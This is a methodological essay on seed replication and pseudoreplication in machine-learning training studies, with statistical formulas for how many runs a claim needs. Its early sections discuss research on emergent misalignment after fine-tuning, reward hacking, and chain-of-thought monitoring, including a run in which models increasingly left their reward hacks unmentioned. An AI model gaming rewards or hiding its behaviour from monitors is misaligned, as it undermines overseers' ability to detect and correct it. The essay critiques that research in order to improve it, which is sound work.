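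The second seed adds especially little here, because a model's alignment before fine-tuning is the same for both seeds. If averaging over seeds left the correlation at −0.60, the p-value for 12 models would be about 0.04. Schreiber and Goldstein did average over seeds when they tested whether larger models become more misaligned. They found a correlation of 0.67 with p = 0.012, which is consistent with a sample of 13 models including GPT-4o. They acknowledge that the two models with the largest effects, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could be responsible for this correlation.

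*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations, and found no clear relationship between model size and susceptibility to misalignment. By its own account, its error estimates therefore omit much of the variation between fine-tuning runs. But an effect of size should still show up across eight models if they cover the relevant range. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, consistent misalignment occurred only above 200 billion parameters.

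### Whether the timing survives a new seed

Misalignment began after step 8 in both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1. In Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who chose step 24 as the stopping point based only on the first Qwen run would have trained the second for 12 steps too long.

Schreiber and Goldstein provide further evidence on timing from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. For four models, accuracy on this test declined on both seeds. The table shows the step before the decline, with the share of the coding skill learned by then in brackets.

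| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 (99.7%) | 8 (100%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 (100%) | 20 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 20 (100%) | 3 (5.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 (0%) | 32 (93.2%) |

Schreiber and Goldstein distinguish models that become untruthful only after mastering the task, for which stopping early helps, from models that become untruthful while still learning it. They name DeepSeek-V3.1-Base on seed 200 and Llama-3.1-70B on seed 100 as the two cases where stopping early fails. But on its other seed, each model learned nearly all of the task before becoming untruthful. The order can therefore depend on the run, so a developer can't look up whether stopping early will work for her model.

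Across the six pairs, the last safe step varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 9 steps, in training that lasts about 40 steps. Some of this variation is measurement error, since the checkpoints were several steps apart. The estimate also comes from only six pairs and excludes every model that declined on only one seed.

A checkpoint counts as safe if its p-value is at least 0.05, so a noisier measurement makes a model look safe for longer. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply a standard error of about 1 point. On a scale from 0 to 10, 720 completions per model could not produce a standard error above about 0.26, so the test must have used far fewer. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded answers that consisted of code, which may explain the shortfall. A difference of one point would count as safe in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base but as misaligned in a model with all 720 completions.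 The late onset of misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, at step 36, could partly reflect this lower sensitivity. Collecting more completions would tend to move the last safe step earlier without any change in the models.

A checkpoint can also be safe on ordinary prompts and unsafe on others. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped Qwen3-235B system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour, such as telling it to be evil, 43% to 48% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% after training on secure code. They conclude that stopping early had only hidden the misalignment in this model. In DeepSeek-V3.1, stopping early seemed to have prevented most of the misalignment.

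When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on different data, consisting of reckless medical advice, the evidence of misalignment was stronger and early stopping was less useful. All 12 models became misaligned, none had a safe checkpoint after step 4, and none could reach 90% of its training progress before becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein report one result per model for this experiment, so the timing could differ with another seed, but a result shared by all 12 models is unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds.

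### Seeds within a base model

Like the three Greek runs, two fine-tuning seeds of one base model repeat the fine-tuning but not the pretraining, so whatever makes that model easy or hard to misalign affects both equally. The evidence in these studies therefore has several levels, and each supports a different kind of claim:

| Level | Claim that repeating it supports | Schreiber and Goldstein | Nadaf's main experiment | Rao and colleagues |
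|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | The result holds for other base models | At most 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning run | The recipe gives the same result again on this base model | 1 or 2 per model | 3 | Not stated |
| Checkpoint | The behaviour began at this point in this run | About 8 per run | – | One every 5 steps |
| Prompt | This checkpoint also misbehaves on other questions | 240 | 83 groups | 8 |
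| Sample | This checkpoint often gives a bad answer to this question | 3 per prompt | 2,100 answers in total | 50 per prompt |

Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models come from at most nine pretraining runs because three pairs, such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, share one.

The width of a confidence interval can depend heavily on which units are treated as independent, as Nadaf's experiment shows. Nadaf removed a particular set of directions from a model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning, to test whether misalignment depends on them. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. If the 2,100 answers behind the 27.7% were independent, its 95% interval would be about ±1.9 points. But answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so Nadaf treats groups of prompts as the unit, which gives an interval of 21.3% to 34.6%, about three and a half times as wide. Nadaf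 states that all the measurements come from one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so even the wider interval describes only that model.

For claims about other base models, fine-tuning runs of the same base model are not independent evidence, just as checkpoints from the same run are not. Schreiber and Goldstein's 11 complete pairs of runs, one pair per base model, give rough estimates of 1.43 for the variance between base models and 0.28 for the variance between runs of one base model. So about 84% of the variance in the strength of misalignment is between base models, or 72% without DeepSeek-V3.1. With a share of 84%, the formula for effective sample size gives about 12 independent runs instead of 22. The average effect has a standard error of 0.38, excluding uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which affects every model because they all answer the same ones. Using 22 unrelated base models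 with one run each would reduce the standard error to 0.28, whereas ten runs for each of the 11 models would reduce it only to 0.36.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses many combinations with one seed for each, which suits questions about how fine-tuning affects models on average. This design can't show when a particular model becomes misaligned, because the timing varied so much between seeds of the same model.

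### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may make timing even less predictable, because the model generates its own training data. A model can't learn to exploit a flaw in its reward (reward hacking) until it has tried the exploit. Suppose it tries the exploit by chance once in 100,000 attempts, and each training step uses 1,000 attempts. On average, the first success comes after about 100 steps, but one run in ten will find the exploit within about 10 steps, and another one in ten will need more than 230. A single run gives only one onset time, so it can't show this spread. Chance matters less if the starting model already uses the exploit often.

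*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research and several other organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. These pressures could vary less between runs than the training step at which a behaviour appears, but testing this requires several runs.

Many recent studies examine whether people can still detect bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google describes a small experimental run in which training also acted directly on the chain of thought. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without this direct pressure, mentions of hacking stayed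 roughly constant.

Google describes this as evidence that the pressure caused the decline and notes that the run was not part of any production model. Both statements are reasonable, but the comparison has only one run on each side, so the seed could account for some of the difference. Repeating the untreated run a few times with different seeds would help a great deal and should be feasible for a small model.

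*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) used checkpoints that Golechha and colleagues had published after training two models to hack their rewards. It tested whether subtle cues in a coding task made the models switch to a different software library, and whether a second model could detect this from their reasoning. For OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, the second model detected 75% of the switches both before reinforcement learning and at step 20. For the other model, GPT-OSS, detection stayed between 88% and 94%. The study describes these results as illustrative and calls for replication with more checkpoints and larger samples. These would better describe the two published training runs, but researchers would have to repeat the reinforcement learning to find out whether reward hacking generally leaves reasoning readable.

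*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reasoning becomes easier to monitor during reinforcement learning on two small models, including Qwen3-4B. It measures early progress by the largest improvement over the base model within the first 300 steps. Using the maximum favours noisy measurements. If ten checkpoints had the same true score and differed only by independent noise, the best would still score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The paper also finds that scores for science, coding and general questions are strongly correlated across checkpoints. As Yule's examples show, three quantities that all rise during training will correlate even if nothing else connects them.

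*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trains models to write more informative reasoning. In one comparison, its error bars show one standard error "across checkpoints or generation seeds", which leaves it unclear whether they include variance between runs. They do if the checkpoints come from separate runs, but not if the checkpoints come from one run or if only the generation of answers varied. On a set of programming problems, the share of cases that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, and ordinary differences between seeds are unlikely to explain that increase. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the score rose only from 3.87 to 3.90 on a scale of 0 to 4, so it matters much more whether the error bars include variance between runs.

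OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) makes the broadest claim, that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. Its evidence is two indirect measures, which OpenAI calls imperfect: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes when asked to. Reinforcement learning can increase this control. The study's summary does not give the number of runs.

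OpenAI had found earlier that models' ability to control their chain of thought falls quickly with more post-training, which usually includes reinforcement learning. This doesn't strictly contradict the later finding, which is only that reinforcement learning can increase control. The direction of the effect may depend on the model, the kind of training or the seed. Comparing several runs of one recipe would show the effect of the seed, while testing the other two explanations would require different base models and different recipes.

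## How often published claims rest on one run

Several of the safety studies above had only one run per condition. Surveys of related fields suggest this is common, but most of these surveys are old, and none found so far counts runs in checkpoint studies.

### What surveys have counted

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) criticised papers that averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best of several. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every paper in that review used five seeds or fewer, as did the review itself. The 2017 paper also split ten runs of the same algorithm into two groups of five and found a significant difference between them (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to make that split, and putting the five best runs in one group and the five worst in the other would typically give a p-value of about 0.003. The demonstration therefore shows that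 five runs can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

*Run, Forest, Run?* (2020) reviewed 45 papers that use machine learning to make predictions about software. Only four reran their models with different seeds, but 22 repeated the split of their data into training and test sets. Repeating the split normally means training again, so a paper that used one seed may still have several runs.

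In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language processing papers, for articles containing both "random seed" and "neural network". He read 85 articles from 2015 to 2021 and sorted them into five categories by how they used the seed. In 24 of them (28%), the researchers used a single fixed seed.

Bethard's headline figure, that more than half of the articles used seeds in a risky way, is higher than the rate of single runs because it also includes 24 articles that trained several seeds to compare methods. Bethard considers this risky because it leaves every other setting, such as the learning rate, unchanged. The 28% figure for single runs may be too low. Another 25 articles chose the best of several seeds or combined several runs into one model, and either practice can produce a single score with no measure of spread. The search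 also missed articles that never mention a seed, and Bethard thinks these probably used only one. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, cited his count as evidence of poor practice. They fine-tuned a model with five seeds on each of 13 tasks and warned that five might not be enough for general conclusions.

The most recent count, *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), examined model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models. It covered the 100 most downloaded fine-tuned language models and 200 drawn at random from the rest. In the random group, 56% of the cards listed a fixed seed, and 84% of those seeds were 42. Only 2.5% of the cards mentioned that results vary between seeds. These figures measure only what developers disclose, and some may have done other runs that their cards don't mention.

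Two cards stated that the released model was the best of three seeds. On average, the best of three runs scores about 0.85 standard deviations above the average for its recipe, which would be 3.7 points with the Greek study's standard deviation of 4.4 points. Anyone who repeats such a recipe should therefore expect a lower score.

| Survey | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* | Deep reinforcement learning papers, up to 2017 | Seeds used | Five or fewer in every paper |
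| *Run, Forest, Run?* | 45 software prediction papers, up to 2020 | Papers that reran models with different seeds | 4 (9%) |
| Bethard | 85 language-processing articles, 2015–2021 | Articles whose main use of seeds was a single fixed seed | 24 (28%) |
| *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* | 198 model cards from the random group, 2026 | Cards that mention variation between seeds | 5 (2.5%) |
| *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* | 98 model cards from the most downloaded group, 2026 | Cards that mention variation between seeds | 0 |

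These percentages are not comparable, because each survey counted something different. The first three are also old and predate most research on large language models.

Other statements about how common the practice is are impressions. According to *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of computer vision, papers almost never combine results from several runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, write that claims of equal performance often rest on two or three runs per method. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning, almost nobody trains with the hundred or so seeds needed to establish a gain of two percentage points.

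### An expert judgement about interpretability

For interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, the best available evidence is a judgement in a position paper from June 2026. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues write that "Most circuit analysis studies a single model—often a single checkpoint". They add that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, nobody typically knows whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium, in a model trained with another seed, or earlier in training.

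Three of the paper's six authors helped to build Pythia or the MultiBERTs, so they know how researchers use such collections. But they did not count papers, so their statement can't be turned into a percentage. They also use it to argue for more research on how models change during training, which would make studies of many checkpoints more common and create more opportunities for pseudoreplication. A study of one checkpoint can't make that mistake, although its conclusions may still be too general.

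### Why single runs became normal

Cost is one reason studies rely on a single training run. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pythia* that they considered training several runs of each model but decided that doing so rigorously would be "ruinously expensive", with 25 seeds costing an estimated 10 million dollars. They trained one copy of each model because they thought this would have the most impact for the money.

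Pythia's own figures show that the largest models used most of the compute. Training all eight sizes once took 136,070 GPU-hours, 53% of which went to the 12-billion-parameter model. The three smallest models, with up to 410 million parameters, took 4,080 GPU-hours in total, or 3%. Training 25 seeds of those three would have taken 102,000 GPU-hours, less than training the full set once, and two extra seeds of each would have added only 6% to the total. Limited compute is therefore a strong reason to train large models only once, but a weak one for the small models, for which PolyPythias later added nine seeds per size.

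The Pythia team trained each model size four times. They used two versions of the data, one with near-duplicate texts removed, and later retrained every model after correcting some settings. Because the four runs differ in data or settings, they can't be used to estimate between-run variance. But the team reran all its analyses on the retrained models and reports that the corrections had no significant effect on the findings. This is some evidence that the findings don't depend on the details of one run.

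Another reason is a misunderstanding about reproducibility. Bethard quotes articles that fixed the seed to make their results reproducible. At best, a fixed seed lets someone else repeat the same run, but it doesn't show what would happen in another run. Bethard also notes that some software has produced different results even with the same seed.

*Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* also mentions time pressure, and describes how researchers can select a lucky run without meaning to when they adjust a method many times and keep the version that scores best. Even an adjustment with no real effect can change the course of training much as a new seed would, so the best score may reflect luck as well as good ideas.

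### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has authors state in a checklist whether their paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) answered "No" for *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*. They explained that in pretraining, "full repeated-seed runs are often prohibitively expensive", and described reporting single runs as common practice.

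To compensate, they tested their method with different numbers of machines, patterns of communication and model sizes. Oksanen similarly preferred many unreplicated experiments in different places. A method that made no difference would win six out of six independent comparisons only one time in 64. Comparisons that share seeds are less informative, because the same lucky start could affect several of them.

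Authors can also answer "Yes" on the checklist without repeating a run. The guidelines accept error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for the experiments behind the main claims. Authors should state which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the split between training and test data, the starting weights or the overall run, but the guidelines don't require any particular source. Error bars that capture only the choice of test questions therefore satisfy the checklist if correctly described, even when the claim is about a training recipe.

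The benchmark tables in *Pythia* show how error bars from single runs can mislead when they are used to support claims about training recipes. On WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, the 410-million-parameter model scored 0.567 ± 0.049 and the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.365 ± 0.047, a difference of about three standard errors. Each score comes from one run, so the error bars can't include variation between runs, and their size is what one would expect from a test with about 100 questions. They suggest that the smaller model was better on questions of this kind, but not that models of its size usually are. Another 410-million-parameter model, trained on the data without near-duplicates, scored only 0.471.

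Error bars over seeds can also come from a single training run. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) fine-tuned language models to do machine-learning research and reported averages and standard deviations over three seeds. In their main tables, the seeds repeat only the evaluation, not the training. Their separate experiments with different training seeds are the ones that test whether the recipe works reliably.

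### Seven studies of learning over training

The table below compares seven studies that are well known or illustrate different designs. They are not a random sample, so they can't show how often published claims rest on one run.

Two of the studies are about circuits. Olsson and colleagues (2022) linked the formation of induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to use information from earlier in the text. Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked several circuits through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. Dashes mark unverified counts.

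| Study | Runs per condition | Checkpoints | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues (2022) | – | – | Induction heads form abruptly early in training, as in-context learning improves |
| Biderman and colleagues (2023), on word frequency | 1 per size | 6 per model in their main table | After step 65,000, models with at least 2.8B parameters do better on tasks whose terms are common in the training data |
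| Hu and colleagues (2023) | 40 per task | – | Under some recipes, runs take different routes through training |
| Tigges and colleagues (2024) | 1 per size in the original Pythia suite | Up to 154 available per model | Circuits keep the same general mechanism while their individual components change |
| Rivière and Trott (2025) | 9 | 154 per run | Changes in word-order preference predict changes in disambiguation |
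| Trott (2025) | 9 per size | 16 per run | Attention to the preceding token appears around step 1,000 |
| Michaelov and colleagues (2025) | 6 per architecture | More than 1,400 in total | Models pass through the same phases of behaviour |

Using one run is not in itself pseudoreplication. A researcher who plots one run's checkpoints and describes the curve has not treated them as independent evidence.

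Another analysis in *Pythia* used single runs without pseudoreplication. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models memorise text better when they see it late in training. They checked the start of every training sequence and found that memorised sequences appeared throughout training as if at random, at a constant rate. The observations were individual sequences, not checkpoints, so using a single run was a reasonable way to describe each model.

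Later studies with better methods still contradicted the conclusion, finding that models do memorise text more when they see it later in training, according to the 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues. They attribute the different result to the methods, so extra seeds analysed in the original way might have given the same wrong answer.

By contrast, Rivière and Trott had nine runs, but their regression came closer to pseudoreplication because it did not account for differences in slope between seeds. The number of runs in a paper is therefore a poor guide to whether its statistics are valid.

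The word-frequency claim has a different weakness. The *Pythia* paper describes a "phase change" after step 65,000, but its multiplication results look more gradual. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the most and least common numbers when the prompt included four solved examples.

| Step | 2.8B model | 12B model |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
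| 65,000 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

In the larger model, the gap grew at every checkpoint and was already large by step 65,000. The checkpoints are 26,000 steps apart, too far to locate a sudden change precisely. More checkpoints from the same runs would help, because the question is when these models changed.

Agreement between model sizes is also weaker evidence about timing than it seems. All Pythia models saw the same data in the same order, so if one stretch of data triggered a change, every size would have reached that stretch at the same step. For claims about timing, the eight sizes resemble a seed block more than eight independent runs. The same concern applies to any study that compares circuits across the original Pythia models.

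Olsson and colleagues' claim that induction heads form now depends less on the number of runs in the original paper, because others have repeated the finding. Trott notes that researchers have since found these heads in models of various sizes and seen them develop similarly during training. Howe trained 30 small transformers from different seeds, and all of them acquired the corresponding copying ability within a fairly narrow window of training.

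### What an audit of checkpoint studies would record

An audit could cover all papers from a given conference that compare at least two checkpoints of the same run. This would include papers that never mention a seed, which Bethard's search missed. For each main claim, the auditor would record four things.

The auditor would count the independent runs per condition and note what each seed changed. A seed may set the starting weights, the data order, the sampling of answers or the choice of prompts. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), for example, used seeds to choose prompts. An irregular curve appeared only with seed 0, because its small sets of prompts happened to contain only positive reviews. Retraining the models would not have exposed this, but repeating the experiment with other prompts did.

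Reports should also list replication separately from any overall score, because a high total can hide its absence. *RoboSeed* (2026), an evaluation of robot-control models, awards 20 points for each of five checks of the evidence. One check requires complete evaluations of at least three independent training seeds. None of the models passed it, but several still scored 80 out of 100.

The record should state how many checkpoints each run has, how far apart they are, which part of training they cover, and whether the researchers removed the trend before correlating two quantities.

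The auditor would identify the unit that the analysis treats as independent, often from the number of observations or the degrees of freedom. The choice of unit can matter a great deal even when no checkpoints are involved. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* examines pairs of models, and each model appears in several pairs. Resampling models instead of pairs makes its confidence intervals two to three times wider, and the paper uses the wider ones.

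Trott distinguishes idiographic research, which describes one case, from nomothetic research, which seeks general rules. He argues that research on models' internal mechanisms usually aims to find general rules, although it studies particular models and nobody has defined a representative sample of language models. An audit of published claims would therefore record whether each claim concerns one model, a training recipe or language models in general.

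The auditor should also record which property is supposed to be the same in other models. Trott lists five possibilities: what a component does, when it develops, where it is located, how it interacts with other components, and which region of weight space it occupies. A study can support some of these and not others. Trott's own results were more consistent for timing than for location.

With these records, the auditor could report what share of claims rest on one run and what share rest on pseudoreplication. A claim about a training recipe would count as pseudoreplicated if its statistical test treats checkpoints from the same run as independent, however many runs the study has.

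## How many runs a claim needs

The number of runs a claim needs depends on the kind of claim and, in most cases, on how much runs of the same recipe differ. It ranges from one to more than a hundred, and researchers can usually estimate it with a short calculation before training.

### Whether a behaviour occurs

One run is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. It takes many more to show that it doesn't, because a few runs can easily miss something rare. If the behaviour appears in a share $p$ of all runs of a recipe, the chance of seeing it in none of $k$ runs is $(1-p)^k$. The largest $p$ that keeps this chance at 5% or more is the 95% upper limit:

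$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Runs, all without the behaviour | It could still occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% of runs |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

All 40 of Hu and colleagues' image-classification runs took the same route through training, so another route could still occur in up to 7% of runs.

Extra checkpoints do not lower these limits. With eight runs, the limit is 31%, but counting 20 checkpoints from each run as 160 independent trials would wrongly give 2%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models with random rewards, warns against this kind of pooling. Its limit for eight runs is 37% because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

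By the same reasoning, seeing a behaviour at least once with 95% probability takes $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ runs, rounded up, where $p$ is the fraction of all runs in which the behaviour occurs. That is 5 runs if it occurs in half of all runs, 14 if it occurs in one in five, 29 for one in ten and 299 for one in a hundred. These figures assume that the researcher's test always detects the behaviour when it is present.

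### Estimating an average

With $k$ runs, the 95% interval for a recipe's average score is the mean plus or minus $t_{k-1}\,s/\sqrt{k}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation among the runs and $t_{k-1}$ is the multiplier from the t-distribution. The multiplier is large for few runs because they give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The last column uses the 4.4 points from the Greek fine-tuning study.

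| Runs | Half-width in standard deviations | Half-width in points if $s$ = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 40 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 11 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Going from two runs to three makes the confidence interval less than a third as wide. After about ten runs, the t multiplier changes little, so halving the interval again takes about four times as many runs.

The standard deviation can vary greatly between tests of the same models. Knopov and Shvai examined the 25 MultiBERTs after fine-tuning on several tasks. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 6.1 points on RTE, a small test of the same skill. Ten runs would give the average to within about 0.15 points on MNLI and 4.4 points on RTE.

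### Comparing two recipes with shared seeds

Suppose a researcher trains one model with recipe A and one with recipe B from each of $k$ seeds, then calculates the difference in score for each seed. If the recipes are equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The exact sign-flip test therefore tries all $2^k$ ways of assigning signs to the differences and counts how many give a total at least as far from zero as the observed total.

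As in the wild cluster bootstrap, the real assignment and its mirror image always count, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than

$$\frac{2}{2^k} = 2^{1-k}$$

When two recipes are compared on matched seeds, the smallest p-value a two-sided sign test can give is 0.25 with three runs per recipe, 0.125 with four, 0.0625 with five and 0.031 with six, so a significant result at the 5% level needs at least six. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) used four matched seeds and acknowledges that even unanimous results could not reach significance. A researcher who makes three comparisons and divides the 5% equally among them needs at least seven runs per recipe.

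The limit also makes p-values a poor guide to the size of an effect. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, compared small agents that learn to find an object in a grid world, some with a memory and some without. In several comparisons, one agent did better than the other on all ten seeds. The p-values were all 0.002, the lowest possible with ten seeds, although the average gaps ranged from 4.5 to 34.1 percentage points.

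A paired t-test has no such limit. With three seeds, the result is significant if the average difference is more than 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences. But the test assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and three values are too few to confirm that. The sign-flip test assumes only that the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero when the recipes are equally good.

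To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\Delta$, a researcher needs about $8(s/\Delta)^2$ seeds, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. Krishnamachari recommends this rule. Reveron-Fonseca used the same calculation and found that the grid-world comparison needed 3 seeds for a gap of 20 points, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points. Three seeds are too few in practice, because the study's sign-flip test can't give a significant result with fewer than six.

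### Comparing two independent groups

If the recipes don't share seeds, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. A result is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and for this to happen 80% of the time the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. With $d$ as the gap divided by $\sigma$, this gives

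$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2} \text{ runs per group}$$

The formula treats $\sigma$ as known, but the researcher has to estimate it from the same runs, so the t-test sets a higher threshold. The difference matters most for small groups. For a gap of 2 standard deviations, the formula gives 4 runs per group, but a t-test needs 6. For a gap of 3, the formula gives 2 and the t-test needs 4. The table shows what a t-test can detect with 80% probability.

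| Runs per group | Smallest detectable gap, in standard deviations | In points if $\sigma$ = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Tests that reshuffle runs between the groups also have a lowest possible p-value. Six runs can form two groups of three in 20 ways, so the lowest two-sided p-value is 0.1. With four runs per group, it is 0.029.

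*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) estimated power by simulation after a five-seed test failed to separate its method from four baselines. It resampled the scores from those five seeds and made each baseline 1.5 times worse than the new method. The test detected this difference 33% of the time with 5 seeds, 69% with 10 and 84% with 15.

A claim that two recipes perform equally well needs a different calculation, because a non-significant difference may just mean that there were too few runs. The researcher has to choose in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, $\delta$, and show that the 90% interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. (The level is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5%.) By Knopov and Shvai's formula, this takes about $17(\sigma/\delta)^2$ runs per recipe for 80% power, plus one or two for small groups.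 They recommend never using fewer than five. They applied the formula to an earlier experiment by Knopov with two runs per method, in which $\sigma$ was 0.008 and $\delta$ was 0.01. Even if the methods were identical, two runs per method had only a 3% chance of showing they were equivalent within the margin, and an 80% chance would have required 12. If the true difference equalled the observed 0.0056, an 80% chance would have required about 42.

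### When runs fall into two groups

These formulas for averages and gaps suit scores that cluster around one value. When some runs learn a skill and others don't, as in the counting and addition experiments, the main quantity to estimate is the share of runs that succeed.

Estimating the share of training runs that succeed takes many runs. If 6 of 10 runs succeed, the 95% interval for the true share is 26% to 88%. Narrowing the interval to 10 points on either side takes about 96 runs when the share is near one half. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% with 80% power takes about the same number in each group.

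With only a few runs, researchers can also miss that the results fall into two groups. If one run in ten fails completely, a set of five runs will include no failures 59% of the time. Knopov and Shvai warn that researchers could then declare two recipes equivalent even though one fails more often. They advise checking each run's result for failure before averaging, but a few runs without a failure can't rule out rare failures.

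Turning a score into a yes-or-no result is a mistake if the runs don't form two groups. Reveron-Fonseca counted an agent as having acquired the task if it passed a threshold on two successive checks. Replaying the saved checkpoints with new random choices changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs. Detecting a 10-point gap in the share of agents that acquired the task would take 93 seeds, compared with 11 for a 10-point gap in the average success rate.

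### Dividing a budget between runs and checkpoints

Suppose each run costs $C_r$ to train and each checkpoint costs $C_c$ to save and evaluate. For $k$ runs with $m$ checkpoints each, the total cost is $k(C_r + mC_c)$ and, as in the earlier derivation, the variance of the average score is $\sigma_b^2/k + \sigma_w^2/(km)$. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

$$m = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{\frac{C_r}{C_c}}$$

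The best number of checkpoints per run therefore doesn't depend on the size of the budget. A larger budget should pay for more runs.

For example, suppose late checkpoints have $\sigma_b$ = 4.4 and $\sigma_w$ = 3 points, training a run takes 100 GPU-hours, and evaluating a checkpoint takes 1. The formula gives 0.68 × 10, or about 7 checkpoints per run. The table compares ways to use up to 1,070 GPU-hours.

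| Runs | Checkpoints per run | Cost (GPU-hours) | Standard error (points) | Half-width of 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,010 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 7 | 1,070 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 18 | 1,062 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 114 | 1,070 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 970 | 1,070 | 4.4 | Impossible to estimate |

Ten runs with seven checkpoints each are best, but nine runs with 18 each are almost as good, so the researcher doesn't have to know $\sigma_w/\sigma_b$ precisely. These figures assume that deviations within a run are independent. If neighbouring checkpoints are correlated, she should space the seven out over the period when the score is level.

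For a claim about when a behaviour begins, the spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely each run's onset time can be measured. If checkpoints are $g$ steps apart, rounding to the nearest one adds a variance of about $g^2/12$. Even if $g$ is as large as the standard deviation of onset times between runs, this increases the total standard deviation by only 4%. In the emergent misalignment study, the last safe step varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 9 steps, so saving a checkpoint at every step instead of every fourth would have barely improved the estimate of its average.

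The number of test items can also limit the precision of a comparison. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that 21 paired seeds would estimate the gap between the two agents to within 5 points on the 64 maps used for testing. Matching that precision for unseen maps of the same kind would take 178 seeds, because the choice of 64 maps contributes an error that more seeds can't reduce. Adding maps would take much less compute.

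### Cheaper designs

All these calculations need an estimate of the between-run standard deviation, which usually comes from a small pilot. Small pilots often underestimate it. *How Many Random Seeds?* gives an example in which the correct standard deviation leads to 17 runs per group, but an estimate that is 40% too low leads to 7. An error of that size can easily happen with a pilot of five runs.

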